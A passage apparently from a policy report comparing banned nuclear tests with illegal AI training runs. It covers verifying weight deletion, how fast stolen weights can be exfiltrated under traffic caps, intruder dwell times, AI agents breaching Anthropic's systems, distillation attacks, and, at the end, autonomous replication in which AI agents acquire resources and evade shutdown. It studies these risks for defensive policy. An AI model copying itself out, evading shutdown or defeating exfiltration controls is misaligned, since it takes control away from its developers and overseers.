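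The American case has a similar weakness. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, independently found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site, at the time the Americans had given. The wave pattern could fit an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. Liang reports that NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. No other government had confirmed it by mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from PISM, a Polish research institute. The public evidence therefore shows that something small shook the ground near Lop Nur, but not whether it was a nuclear test. The United States may have better evidence that it has not published.

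Five years and seven months passed between the alleged test and the accusation, but the detection time may have been much shorter. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded the two events as they happened, ThePrint reports. A former senior American official told CNN, in a story republished by the Californian broadcaster KION, that the information about the test had been declassified. So some part of the American government had probably known or believed for some time that China had carried out a test, but outsiders cannot tell whether it took a week or four years to reach that view.

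If the charge is true, a single 10-ton test would have done the United States very little military harm. Explosions below 100 tons can help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, according to a 2012 US National Academies study that Liang cites. The United States has held more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and China has held 45 widely acknowledged ones. DiNanno worried more about the growth of China's arsenal, which he expects to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The test ban does not limit warhead numbers, and China can build more of a design that it tested before 1996.

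The harm would be greater if China has held a series of such tests, as DiNanno implied by using the plural "tests". The National Academies found that explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its warheads and check some new designs. Several years of such explosions without a response would begin to resemble the Soviet advantage that worried Kennedy. Even then, the United States would have its arsenal and could resume testing. President Trump said in October 2025 that it would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. The experiment that his Energy Department announced on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

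The delay made the charge much harder to prove. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so by 2026 too little remained to be worth measuring. Inspectors have no right to visit Lop Nur while the treaty is not in force. Without proof, the United States can hardly turn world opinion against China or persuade other governments to impose sanctions. But it can still restore its military position as easily as it could have in 2020.

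Responding to uncertain evidence with a test is also dangerous. If the signal was an earthquake, an American test in reply would be the first breach, and other countries could use it to justify their own. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any resumption of testing would "risk triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

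Governments have looked for a way to settle the matter. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on detecting tests of any size. CNN reported in October that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's test sites, and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not suggested laboratory visits. The prospects for talks worsened that month, when the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

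### North Korea's six tests

North Korea's six nuclear tests were easy to detect, and nobody disputed them. They took place in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, when the monitoring network was only 60% complete, and more than 100 monitoring facilities recorded the last and largest.

North Korea never signed the test-ban treaty, and it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But after its first test, in 2006, the UN Security Council ordered it to conduct no more, so the next five broke a binding demand. The council also imposed or tightened sanctions after every test. It took five days after the first test, 82 days after the fifth and eight days after the sixth, which is fast by the standards of international diplomacy.

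The sanctions hurt North Korea's economy but did not reverse its nuclear programme. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that the programme was still "growing in size and sophistication", and that Russia, which had once joined in opposing it, now called it a "closed issue". This is very close to what Iklé had predicted. North Korea was an adventurous violator, and Russia came to value its help more than the sanctions. The council voted within weeks, but the response time is still increasing because no measure has yet had the effect the council wanted.

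Slow detection did not cause the failure to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and it isn't obvious that a lack of time did either. The first explosion was small, and nearly eleven years passed between it and the sixth. A better bargain or a tougher embargo in 2007 might have stopped the programme while North Korea had only a few unreliable bombs. The programme's survival shows that the responses governments tried did not work, but not that every possible response would have failed. NIPP (2021), an American policy institute, studied North Korea alongside three older cases, including Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty between 1919 and 1935. It chose cases in which the violation was beyond dispute and the struggle over enforcement lasted years.

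In 1961 the Soviet Union and the United States both had large arsenals, so each new test could change only who was ahead, and the other side could match it. North Korea's first test, however, showed that a country without nuclear weapons had acquired one. It had already produced the plutonium and built the device, so even an alarm within six minutes came after the step that mattered most to its neighbours.

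Those neighbours cannot restore their position by matching North Korea. Without an agreement, South Korea and Japan could build their own bombs, which might balance North Korea's but would also spread the weapons that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exists to contain. They have relied on the American arsenal for protection instead. This gives North Korea a strong reason not to use its bombs, but does not remove them. An attack might have destroyed the bombs early on, but the risk of nuclear retaliation grows with every warhead North Korea builds.

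After a banned test, established nuclear powers can usually restore the balance between themselves, even if they learn of the test years late. When the test reveals a new nuclear state, they can deter it from using the bomb and encourage it to disarm, but they have no dependable way to make it do so. A new nuclear state can still choose to give up its weapons. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990, when its government decided that it no longer needed them.

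## Knowledge that remains after a banned nuclear test or training run

After South Africa dismantled its bombs, the engineers who had built them still knew how to build more. A nuclear test also leaves knowledge behind, because the explosion destroys the device almost at once but the country that conducts the test keeps its measurements. If nobody can take that knowledge away, at least part of what a banned test achieves cannot be undone, even before any inspector could respond.

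### What designers learn from a test

A nuclear test shows whether a design works and what its yield is, meaning the size of the explosion. Designers also use the measurements to check their codes, the computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories about how they use test results. A later version of the paper is a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

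A modern American code ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, and the designers said it still left out important physics. They therefore adjusted each code until its predictions matched measurements from real explosions, and used a new code only once it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. A predicted yield counted as "pretty good" if the real one came within 25% of it. Between 10% and 30% of American tests served mainly to investigate the physics and the codes rather than to try out a particular weapon.

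Designers can learn only a limited amount from one nuclear test. Instruments inside the bomb would stop it from working, so designers mostly see the combined result of everything that happened, and several models may fit that result equally well. One designer warned that a model could look right in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another. This is a reason to worry more about a series of secret tests than about a single one.

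Measurements from nuclear tests remain useful for decades. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, describes its past test results as "irreplaceable" in *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016). Each laboratory experiment can check only part of the physics that a real explosion checks all together. With better computers, designers can compare the results of a 1970s test with a more detailed simulation than anyone could have run at the time.

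### Testing, then stopping

France planned its last tests to gain knowledge it could use after testing ended. When President Mitterrand suspended testing in 1992, French weapons scientists were already preparing for a future with few or no tests. They had an idea for "robust" warheads, which would be less sensitive to manufacturing changes and to physics that the codes did not yet describe well, and they wanted to try it in real explosions while they still could. President Chirac allowed a final series in 1995–96, and in January 1996 he announced that France would stop testing permanently. CEA (2026) counts 210 French tests in all.

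France then signed and ratified the test-ban treaty and dismantled its Pacific test centre. It has since designed two new warheads, one for aircraft and one for submarines, without testing either. This cost about €7 billion of public money over 20 years, much of it for supercomputers, an X-ray machine that films imploding metal, and a very large laser. The CEA, which runs the programme, calls it a success, but nobody outside can check the new warheads by exploding one, as was done with the old ones.

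India did something similar in three days, exploding three devices on 11 May 1998 and two much smaller ones on 13 May. The government held the second pair "to generate additional data for improved computer simulation of designs", according to the Indian Embassy's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998). The same announcement declared the series complete and repeated an offer to consider accepting some of the test-ban treaty's obligations. The two small explosions barely registered on the world's seismic equipment, perhaps because they were deep in a sand dune, according to the Parliament of Australia's *India's tests* (1999). Chidambaram, one of the scientists in charge, later wrote that the tests had enabled India to predict the yields of new designs related to the ones it had tried.

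Neither country violated a treaty, since the French moratorium was voluntary and India had not signed the test ban. But a government that wanted to cheat could follow the same plan by running a short series, keeping the data, and then stopping and asking for good relations again. The United States imposed sanctions on India, and an Indian official replied that sanctions could not throttle a self-reliant programme, according to Business Standard's *India Tested H-Bomb On May 11*. Sanctions can make test data harder to use, for example by cutting off supplies of fast computers, but they cannot remove it. A penalty therefore has to deter the test itself or the next series.

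### Whether people can forget how to make a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi disagreed with the many writers on nuclear weapons who say that nobody can ever uninvent the bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, diagrams or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns from a manual. Explicit knowledge lasts as long as the documents do, but tacit knowledge can die out when people stop practising, because it passes from person to person.

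Part of their evidence came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The first plan was for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries, because physicists thought the design would be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of them purified plutonium, which the planners had not foreseen, but many solved practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

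The interviews supported the same conclusion. Designers said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried to write a secret textbook on bomb design but had given up.

Countries with detailed knowledge of another country's bomb still needed years to build their own. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also tried to copy it, with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but took five years and ended up changing the design. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design and still needed several years to master compressing the core with explosives.

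MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that much of this skill would vanish if design and production stopped for long enough, say two generations. A country that wanted the bomb again would have the old documents, but it would in some sense have to reinvent the weapon.

They raised several good objections to this themselves. The countries that copied the bomb also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so the length of their programmes does not show how long the design work took. When they wrote in 1995, every new nuclear state's first test seemed to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the skill were extremely hard to acquire without a teacher. North Korea's first test, in 2006, broke that pattern with a yield of under a kiloton, far below what the country had said to expect. The designers they interviewed may have exaggerated the importance of experience because many of them opposed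 a test ban, although the designers who favoured a ban also considered experience important. Engineers can also learn some of the relevant skills in nuclear power stations or from work on conventional explosives. A group that wanted only a crude bomb might not need most of the skill.

Equipment can replace skill as well. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, gives the example of a method for copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories can now buy a machine for it. Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably make a bomb programme slower and more expensive but would not stop it. Iraq's experience fits this fairly well. It bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but by 1991, after some fifteen years, it still had no final, practical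 design. (Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which accounts for some of the delay.)

The argument seems right about skill, but it is little help against a violator. The skill disappears only after people stop work for decades, and a government that has just tested a bomb has no reason to stop its designers from working. The CEA says training and certifying experts is the main difficulty for a country that can no longer test, and France trains its new designers on the laser and the X-ray machine to preserve the skill.

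Lost skill could still make a disarmament agreement easier to enforce. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for such knowledge to friction because it slows a programme down. If a country needed five years to relearn bomb-making instead of a few months, inspectors would have far longer to notice the attempt, and other governments would have longer to respond.

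### What a training run leaves

An AI training run leaves more behind than a nuclear test does, and what it leaves lasts longer. The developer has the weights and the methods, settings and data that produced them. Using the model also produces outputs, which can help train other models. Anyone who hears about the result also learns that it is possible.

The weights are the most valuable of these. For the leading open models, they take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He writes that an advanced model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. A company that keeps even one copy of its weights therefore avoids almost all the cost of training the model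 again. If it deletes every copy, it must pay for the whole computation again, although the amount of computation needed for a given ability falls each year.

Model weights do not fit neatly into the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Nobody can write down what a model has learned, just as no designer could write a complete textbook of bomb design. But the weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Decay might one day weaken a nuclear programme, but a model that nobody has run for fifty years will perform as well as before, provided that somebody has preserved the file and can still find hardware to run it.

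The knowledge needed to train a model is partly in files and partly in researchers' memories. A developer can delete the code and training data, but its researchers will remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. If the company loses only the weights, it can avoid repeating those failures when it retrains the model. Barnett suggests that governments could track the relatively small number of researchers able to advance the field and interview them regularly. Interviews might reveal a secret project, but they would not remove the researchers' knowledge. Some of this expertise is presumably tacit and would fade if the researchers did other work for long enough. The bigger problem is that AI systems may learn to do AI research, in which case a saved model could supply the expertise its makers had lost.

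A model's outputs are much harder to recover. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small model on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600. The small model was much weaker than the best systems of the time, and 52,000 answers cannot capture everything the original could do. But people can store outputs anywhere, and no developer could prove that its users had deleted theirs. If inspectors stop a run before anyone uses the model, there are no outputs to recover.

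Knowing that something is possible can greatly help others to achieve it. The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic research programme until the American bombs of 1945 showed that the task was feasible, and Stalin then gave it top priority. Britain's test in 1952 encouraged France, which had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that later programmes saved money by concentrating on one method that was already known to work. The same could happen after an illegal training run. A regulator that discovers one faces an awkward choice, because announcing what the model could do would warn other countries but also show every rival developer what to aim for.

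### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models that they built on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy lawyers call "algorithmic disgorgement". The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, according to the American law firm Mintz (2024). When the FTC issued the order, Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt and the election campaigns it had worked on were over, so the order could not undo any influence the company had had.

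In January 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the resulting models within ninety days. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that one commissioner called this a "course correction" because the FTC had previously let violators keep technology that derived much of its value from improperly obtained data. Everalbum continued under the name Paravision. Its engineers still knew what they had learned from building the deleted models, and the company was free to train new ones on photos it had a right to use.

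According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the FTC later made similar demands of an education technology company and of Ring, Amazon's security camera business. Ring had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Experts told CyberScoop that the remedy is effective because it damages a company's business model. A fine may be a small cost by comparison.

In the most recent case, a company reported deleting data twelve years after receiving it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and imposed no financial penalty. It did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had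 deleted the data, and nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos, as The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports. The only public evidence of these deletions is Clarifai's own statements.

The FTC may use the remedy less in future. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures" but added that all options remained open, according to Law360. The European Data Protection Board has said that European regulators have the power to order a company to retrain a model after unlawful data use, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

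These orders work reasonably well for the problem they address. Privacy law doesn't prohibit facial recognition as such, so it doesn't matter if Everalbum builds a new model from lawfully obtained photos. But if a company deleted a model banned for its dangerous capabilities and kept the recipe, it could produce another, so regulators would have to watch its chips indefinitely. They would also need better evidence of deletion than a signed certificate.

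### Proving that a copy is gone

Computer scientists have worked on several versions of this problem, most of them easier than the one a treaty would pose. Much recent research concerns "unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a model that the owner keeps. In *TrustErase* (2026), for example, an auditor receives the altered model, extracts a kind of secret key embedded in its weights, and compares it with the expected key. The auditor can then tell whether the provider made the promised change to that model, but not whether the provider kept an unaltered copy on another machine.

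Testing a model's answers is less reliable still. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (November 2026) concludes that the outputs of a model trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments, cannot show that data are gone, because the information may survive in earlier layers. The paper offers a guarantee for models computed by exact formulas. But the models for which the guarantee covers every weight recognise fewer than half the pictures in a standard test, and the experiments did not include language models.

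Another line of work comes closer to proving that a file has been erased. A verifier has a device fill its entire memory with random data, then requests pieces of that data back. If the device answers correctly, it has no room left for its earlier contents. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that the device could cheat by having another computer store the random data, so the verifier also times the replies, because an answer from a distant computer would arrive too late.

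Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven such methods on three small devices of the kind found in household gadgets. The methods were practical, though they took several seconds on slow devices. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model is more than two million times that size. Even if engineers could scale the method up, it would prove only that one device no longer held the weights, and the model's owner could still have a copy elsewhere. The method was designed to remove malicious software, which a device's owner usually has no wish to keep.

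Inspectors can also compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Altering a file changes its hash, so matching hashes can confirm that a model in one place is the same as a model in another, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This helps inspectors identify a copy once they have found it.

None of these methods can show that no other copy exists. Barnett concludes that it could be infeasible for a state to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with Iran's uranium. They have lost track of it, but they know roughly how much there was, so if they found 300 kg of a 440 kg stock, they would know that some was missing. An inspector who finds one copy of a model's weights learns nothing about how many others exist, because copying does not use up the original.

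The best evidence that no copies of a model remain would probably be a complete record of where its weights had been since training began, from a data centre that outsiders had monitored throughout. A secret, illegal run would have no such record. Governments that trust each other, or a regulator dealing with a domestic company, might accept weaker evidence, such as sworn statements backed by rewards for whistleblowers. Rival states with a lot to lose probably would not, so they would have to monitor every group of chips capable of running the model. Barnett argues that preventing the training would cost far less.

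Timing matters more for a training run than for a nuclear test. If inspectors arrive while all the weights are still inside one building, they can destroy the most dangerous product, including the partly trained versions that developers save during training, although the researchers will still know what they learned. Once a copy may have left the building, the inspectors can no longer be sure that destroying the rest achieves anything.

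| What remains | After a nuclear test | After a training run |
|---|---|---|
| The working product | Nothing: the device has exploded, and each new one needs more plutonium or uranium | The weights, which anyone holding them can copy at almost no cost |
| Data from using it | Yield and other measurements, useful for checking codes for decades | Outputs, which can help train other models and may be in many hands |
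| The method | Designs in files, and skill that fades if people stop practising for decades | Code, settings and training data in files, and the researchers' own skill |
| Proof that it is possible | Permanent once others know | Permanent once others know |
| Whether anyone can verify destruction | Partly: inspectors can account for bombs and material, but not for copied data or memories | Only on a particular machine, unless outsiders monitored the weights from the start |
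| Cost of doing it again | Another bomb and another explosion, which other countries may detect | A full training run if every copy of the weights is gone, and almost nothing if one survives |

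## How fast model weights can be stolen and how late theft is noticed

Once an intruder has access to a model's weights, the time needed to transfer a copy out depends mainly on file size and connection speed.

### From two hours to three months

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if the developer stores each parameter in one byte. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can move that file in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, the transfer takes about three months.

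| Speed of the connection | Half a terabyte | One terabyte | Five terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 93 days | 15 months |

One terabyte is a reasonable size to assume and matches Barnett's figure for the leading open models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters. A later version stores most of them in half a byte each, which reduces the file to roughly 600 gigabytes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, and some could be several times larger.

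A developer can choose a lower row of the table by capping the traffic that leaves the machines holding the weights. This is practical because text takes up far less space than weights do. A long novel is about a megabyte, a millionth of the size of the file. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes the caps that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. Anthropic hoped eventually to set them so low that an attacker who had broken into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. A cap slows down even an intruder whom nobody has detected yet.

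A cap has to be high enough to let customers' answers through. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that its models were producing about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, more than half the size of our imaginary model. If a company capped its traffic at that level and left 1% of it unused, a thief could use the spare 1% to take out a terabyte in five and a half months. Compressing the text and dividing the work among many data centres would allow tighter caps at each one.

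The cap also protects only the copies behind it. A company may keep other copies on research machines or in rented data centres, and an employee with access to the hardware might carry a copy out on a drive.

Stealing a model is harder to catch than training one illegally, because a thief needs to get past the defences of only one machine. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe a possible international system in which each AI chip would have a built-in processor to check that its owner is following agreed rules. Secretly training a forbidden model would mean tampering with a large number of these chips, but extracting a finished model might mean tampering with just one. Among other checks, they suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one in every thousand new chips. This test would have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered chip if a violator had tampered with 1,000,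 but only a 0.1% chance if the violator had tampered with one.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for other organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a worldwide median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. In 52% of the 2025 cases, the affected organisation found the first evidence itself.

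Fourteen days is about 150 times as long as our two-hour transfer, so a victim with an uncapped gigabit connection and a typical detection time would have lost the weights long before it detected the intrusion.

The overall median probably understates how long the theft of weights would go unnoticed, because it includes many criminals who want money quickly. Ransomware gangs, for example, have to announce themselves to demand payment. Spies prefer to stay hidden. The median was 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs. Intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to long intrusions of this kind, which often begin in equipment at the edge of a network, where standard monitoring does not reach.

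Many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days. A company that discovers a spy after 122 days may therefore be unable to work out how the spy got in or what was taken. An AI developer in this position might never learn whether its weights were stolen.

We can use these figures to estimate how low a cap would have to be. To make copying one terabyte take 14 days, the cap must be about 6.6 megabits per second, compared with about 0.76 for 122 days and about 0.23 for 400 days. A cap matched to the median would still fail in about half the cases, and it would leave no time for a response.

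This comparison understates the defender's chance of detecting the theft before the copying finishes. Dwell time starts when the intruder enters, but the copying starts only when the intruder reaches the weights, which might take weeks. A long transfer may also set off an alarm that reading email would not.

On the other hand, Mandiant's median includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found. A state can also study a laboratory's monitoring and wait for a good moment, and a laboratory would be unlike most of Mandiant's clients, who came from more than 16 industries. For a state attacker, 122 days is only a guess, though a better one than 14.

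Theft by employees can go unnoticed for even longer. According to the US Department of Justice, a Google engineer began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account in May 2022. Google detected suspicious uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half later. The files did not include model weights, which are much larger and would have been harder to move unnoticed.

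### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 an American security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company only months earlier. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Its agents entered through software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages about advanced models.

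Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the purchased tools. If so, the 12 hours don't include those days of failed attempts.

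Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. That is fast compared with Mandiant's median, although a spy would have tried harder to hide and would not have reported anything. If the agents had reached the weights, whether this was fast enough would have depended on their bandwidth. An uncapped gigabit connection can carry nearly 11 terabytes in a day, enough for ten copies of our imaginary model. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the agents would have copied about a ninth of the model, which would probably be of little use.

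The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and both have commercial reasons for their views. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

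The case is weak evidence that Anthropic guards its weights better than its salary records, because the startup gave up after a few days and an intelligence service can keep trying for years. It also suggests that Mandiant's 2025 figures on attackers may already be out of date. Kutscher wrote that most successful intrusions that year still came from ordinary human and technical failures, and did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. If AI agents now find a way in faster, intruders could reach the weights sooner, and defenders would have to become faster to keep the same response window.

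### What laboratories can keep out

As of early December 2026, no outsider is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading company's best model. The closest recent incident was in October, when police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

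This clean record doesn't rule out theft, because a company might not know about a theft or might not disclose it. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. These levels are the usual standard for judging a laboratory's defences.

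| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues urged developers to gather all copies of their weights onto a few closely guarded systems, which would also make traffic caps more useful. They thought that reaching the fifth level would take years and require help from national security agencies.

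Laboratories have improved their security since then, but outsiders can hardly measure by how much. The standard Anthropic adopted in 2025, along with its traffic caps, was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, so it was roughly comparable to RAND's third level. No public audit appears to place any leading laboratory at level four or five. Careful maintenance alone would not get a company to those levels, because attackers now start exploiting software flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before a fix is available, according to Kutscher.

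### What the thief can do with the file

In late February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but by then people all over the world had copies.

The owner also loses control over how people use the model. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and correct faults as they appear. None of these protections applies to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The company will also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

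To run the model, however, the thief needs chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them just to hold one terabyte of weights. Many companies, universities and criminal groups could obtain 13, which would be enough for someone who wanted the model's help with a single cyberattack or weapon.

A government that wanted to run the model for millions of workers, or set thousands of copies to work on research, would need far more chips. If it lacked them, the balance of power would shift slowly, and its rivals might notice the chip purchases or the electricity consumption. A state that already had large data centres would not have this problem.

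The thief's lead also shrinks as other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best openly downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. A thief limited to one megabit per second would need about three months to copy a terabyte, so at that pace a comparable model would become free to download at about the time the copying finished. LLaMA's leak mattered less after July 2023, when Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

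This is one of the better arguments for caps, because a slow theft is both easier to catch and worth less to the thief. But the argument has two limits.

The first is that a stolen model loses its advantage as better models appear, but keeps its capabilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will be just as able to do so in five years, although defences may have improved by then and people may have fixed the software flaws that the model could exploit.

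A state might also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, and could then have a stronger model of its own by the time the stolen one was out of date. One of the main disagreements about how much a theft matters is whether a three-month lead could grow in this way. People who expect AI to accelerate AI research sharply will put the time to irreversible harm at weeks after the theft, while those who expect chips and experiments to remain the bottleneck may think the victim can recover its position by training its next model.

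Governments may be able to help the victim stay ahead by restricting the thief's access to chips. They might also punish the thief, if they can establish who it was.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a method called distillation, the competitor asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Stanford researchers who spent less than $600 in 2023 did this on a small scale.

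In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar accusation that February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

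Copying of this kind is much slower than stealing a file. The competitor has to collect the answers, usually over weeks or months, and then pay to train its own model. That model is often weaker than the original, and it can be hard to tell how much of a competitor's progress came from copying rather than its own research.

It also leaves traces, because every question passes through the developer's systems and comes from an account. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, while it was underway and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A developer can then close the accounts within hours, so the timing condition is much easier to meet than for stolen weights. The competitor keeps the answers it already has, but an early response can limit how many it collects.

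The competitor may not need its own accounts, however. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attempts may be fairly easy to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations with a model are much harder to catch. The developer would see only customers asking ordinary questions, and the sale would happen elsewhere.

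## How fast an AI system could spread on its own, and whether it could be removed

Even if no one steals a model's weights, the model could copy itself out of the company, which is called autonomous replication. There is no public record of this happening outside a test. The evidence comes from experiments and from several incidents in 2026 in which models under test broke into real companies' systems.

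### What a spreading system needs

To keep spreading without human help, an AI system needs weights to copy, computers that can run them, and money or a way to do without it. Its copies also have to survive events such as restarts and security updates. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, with defining this threat. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct class of danger.

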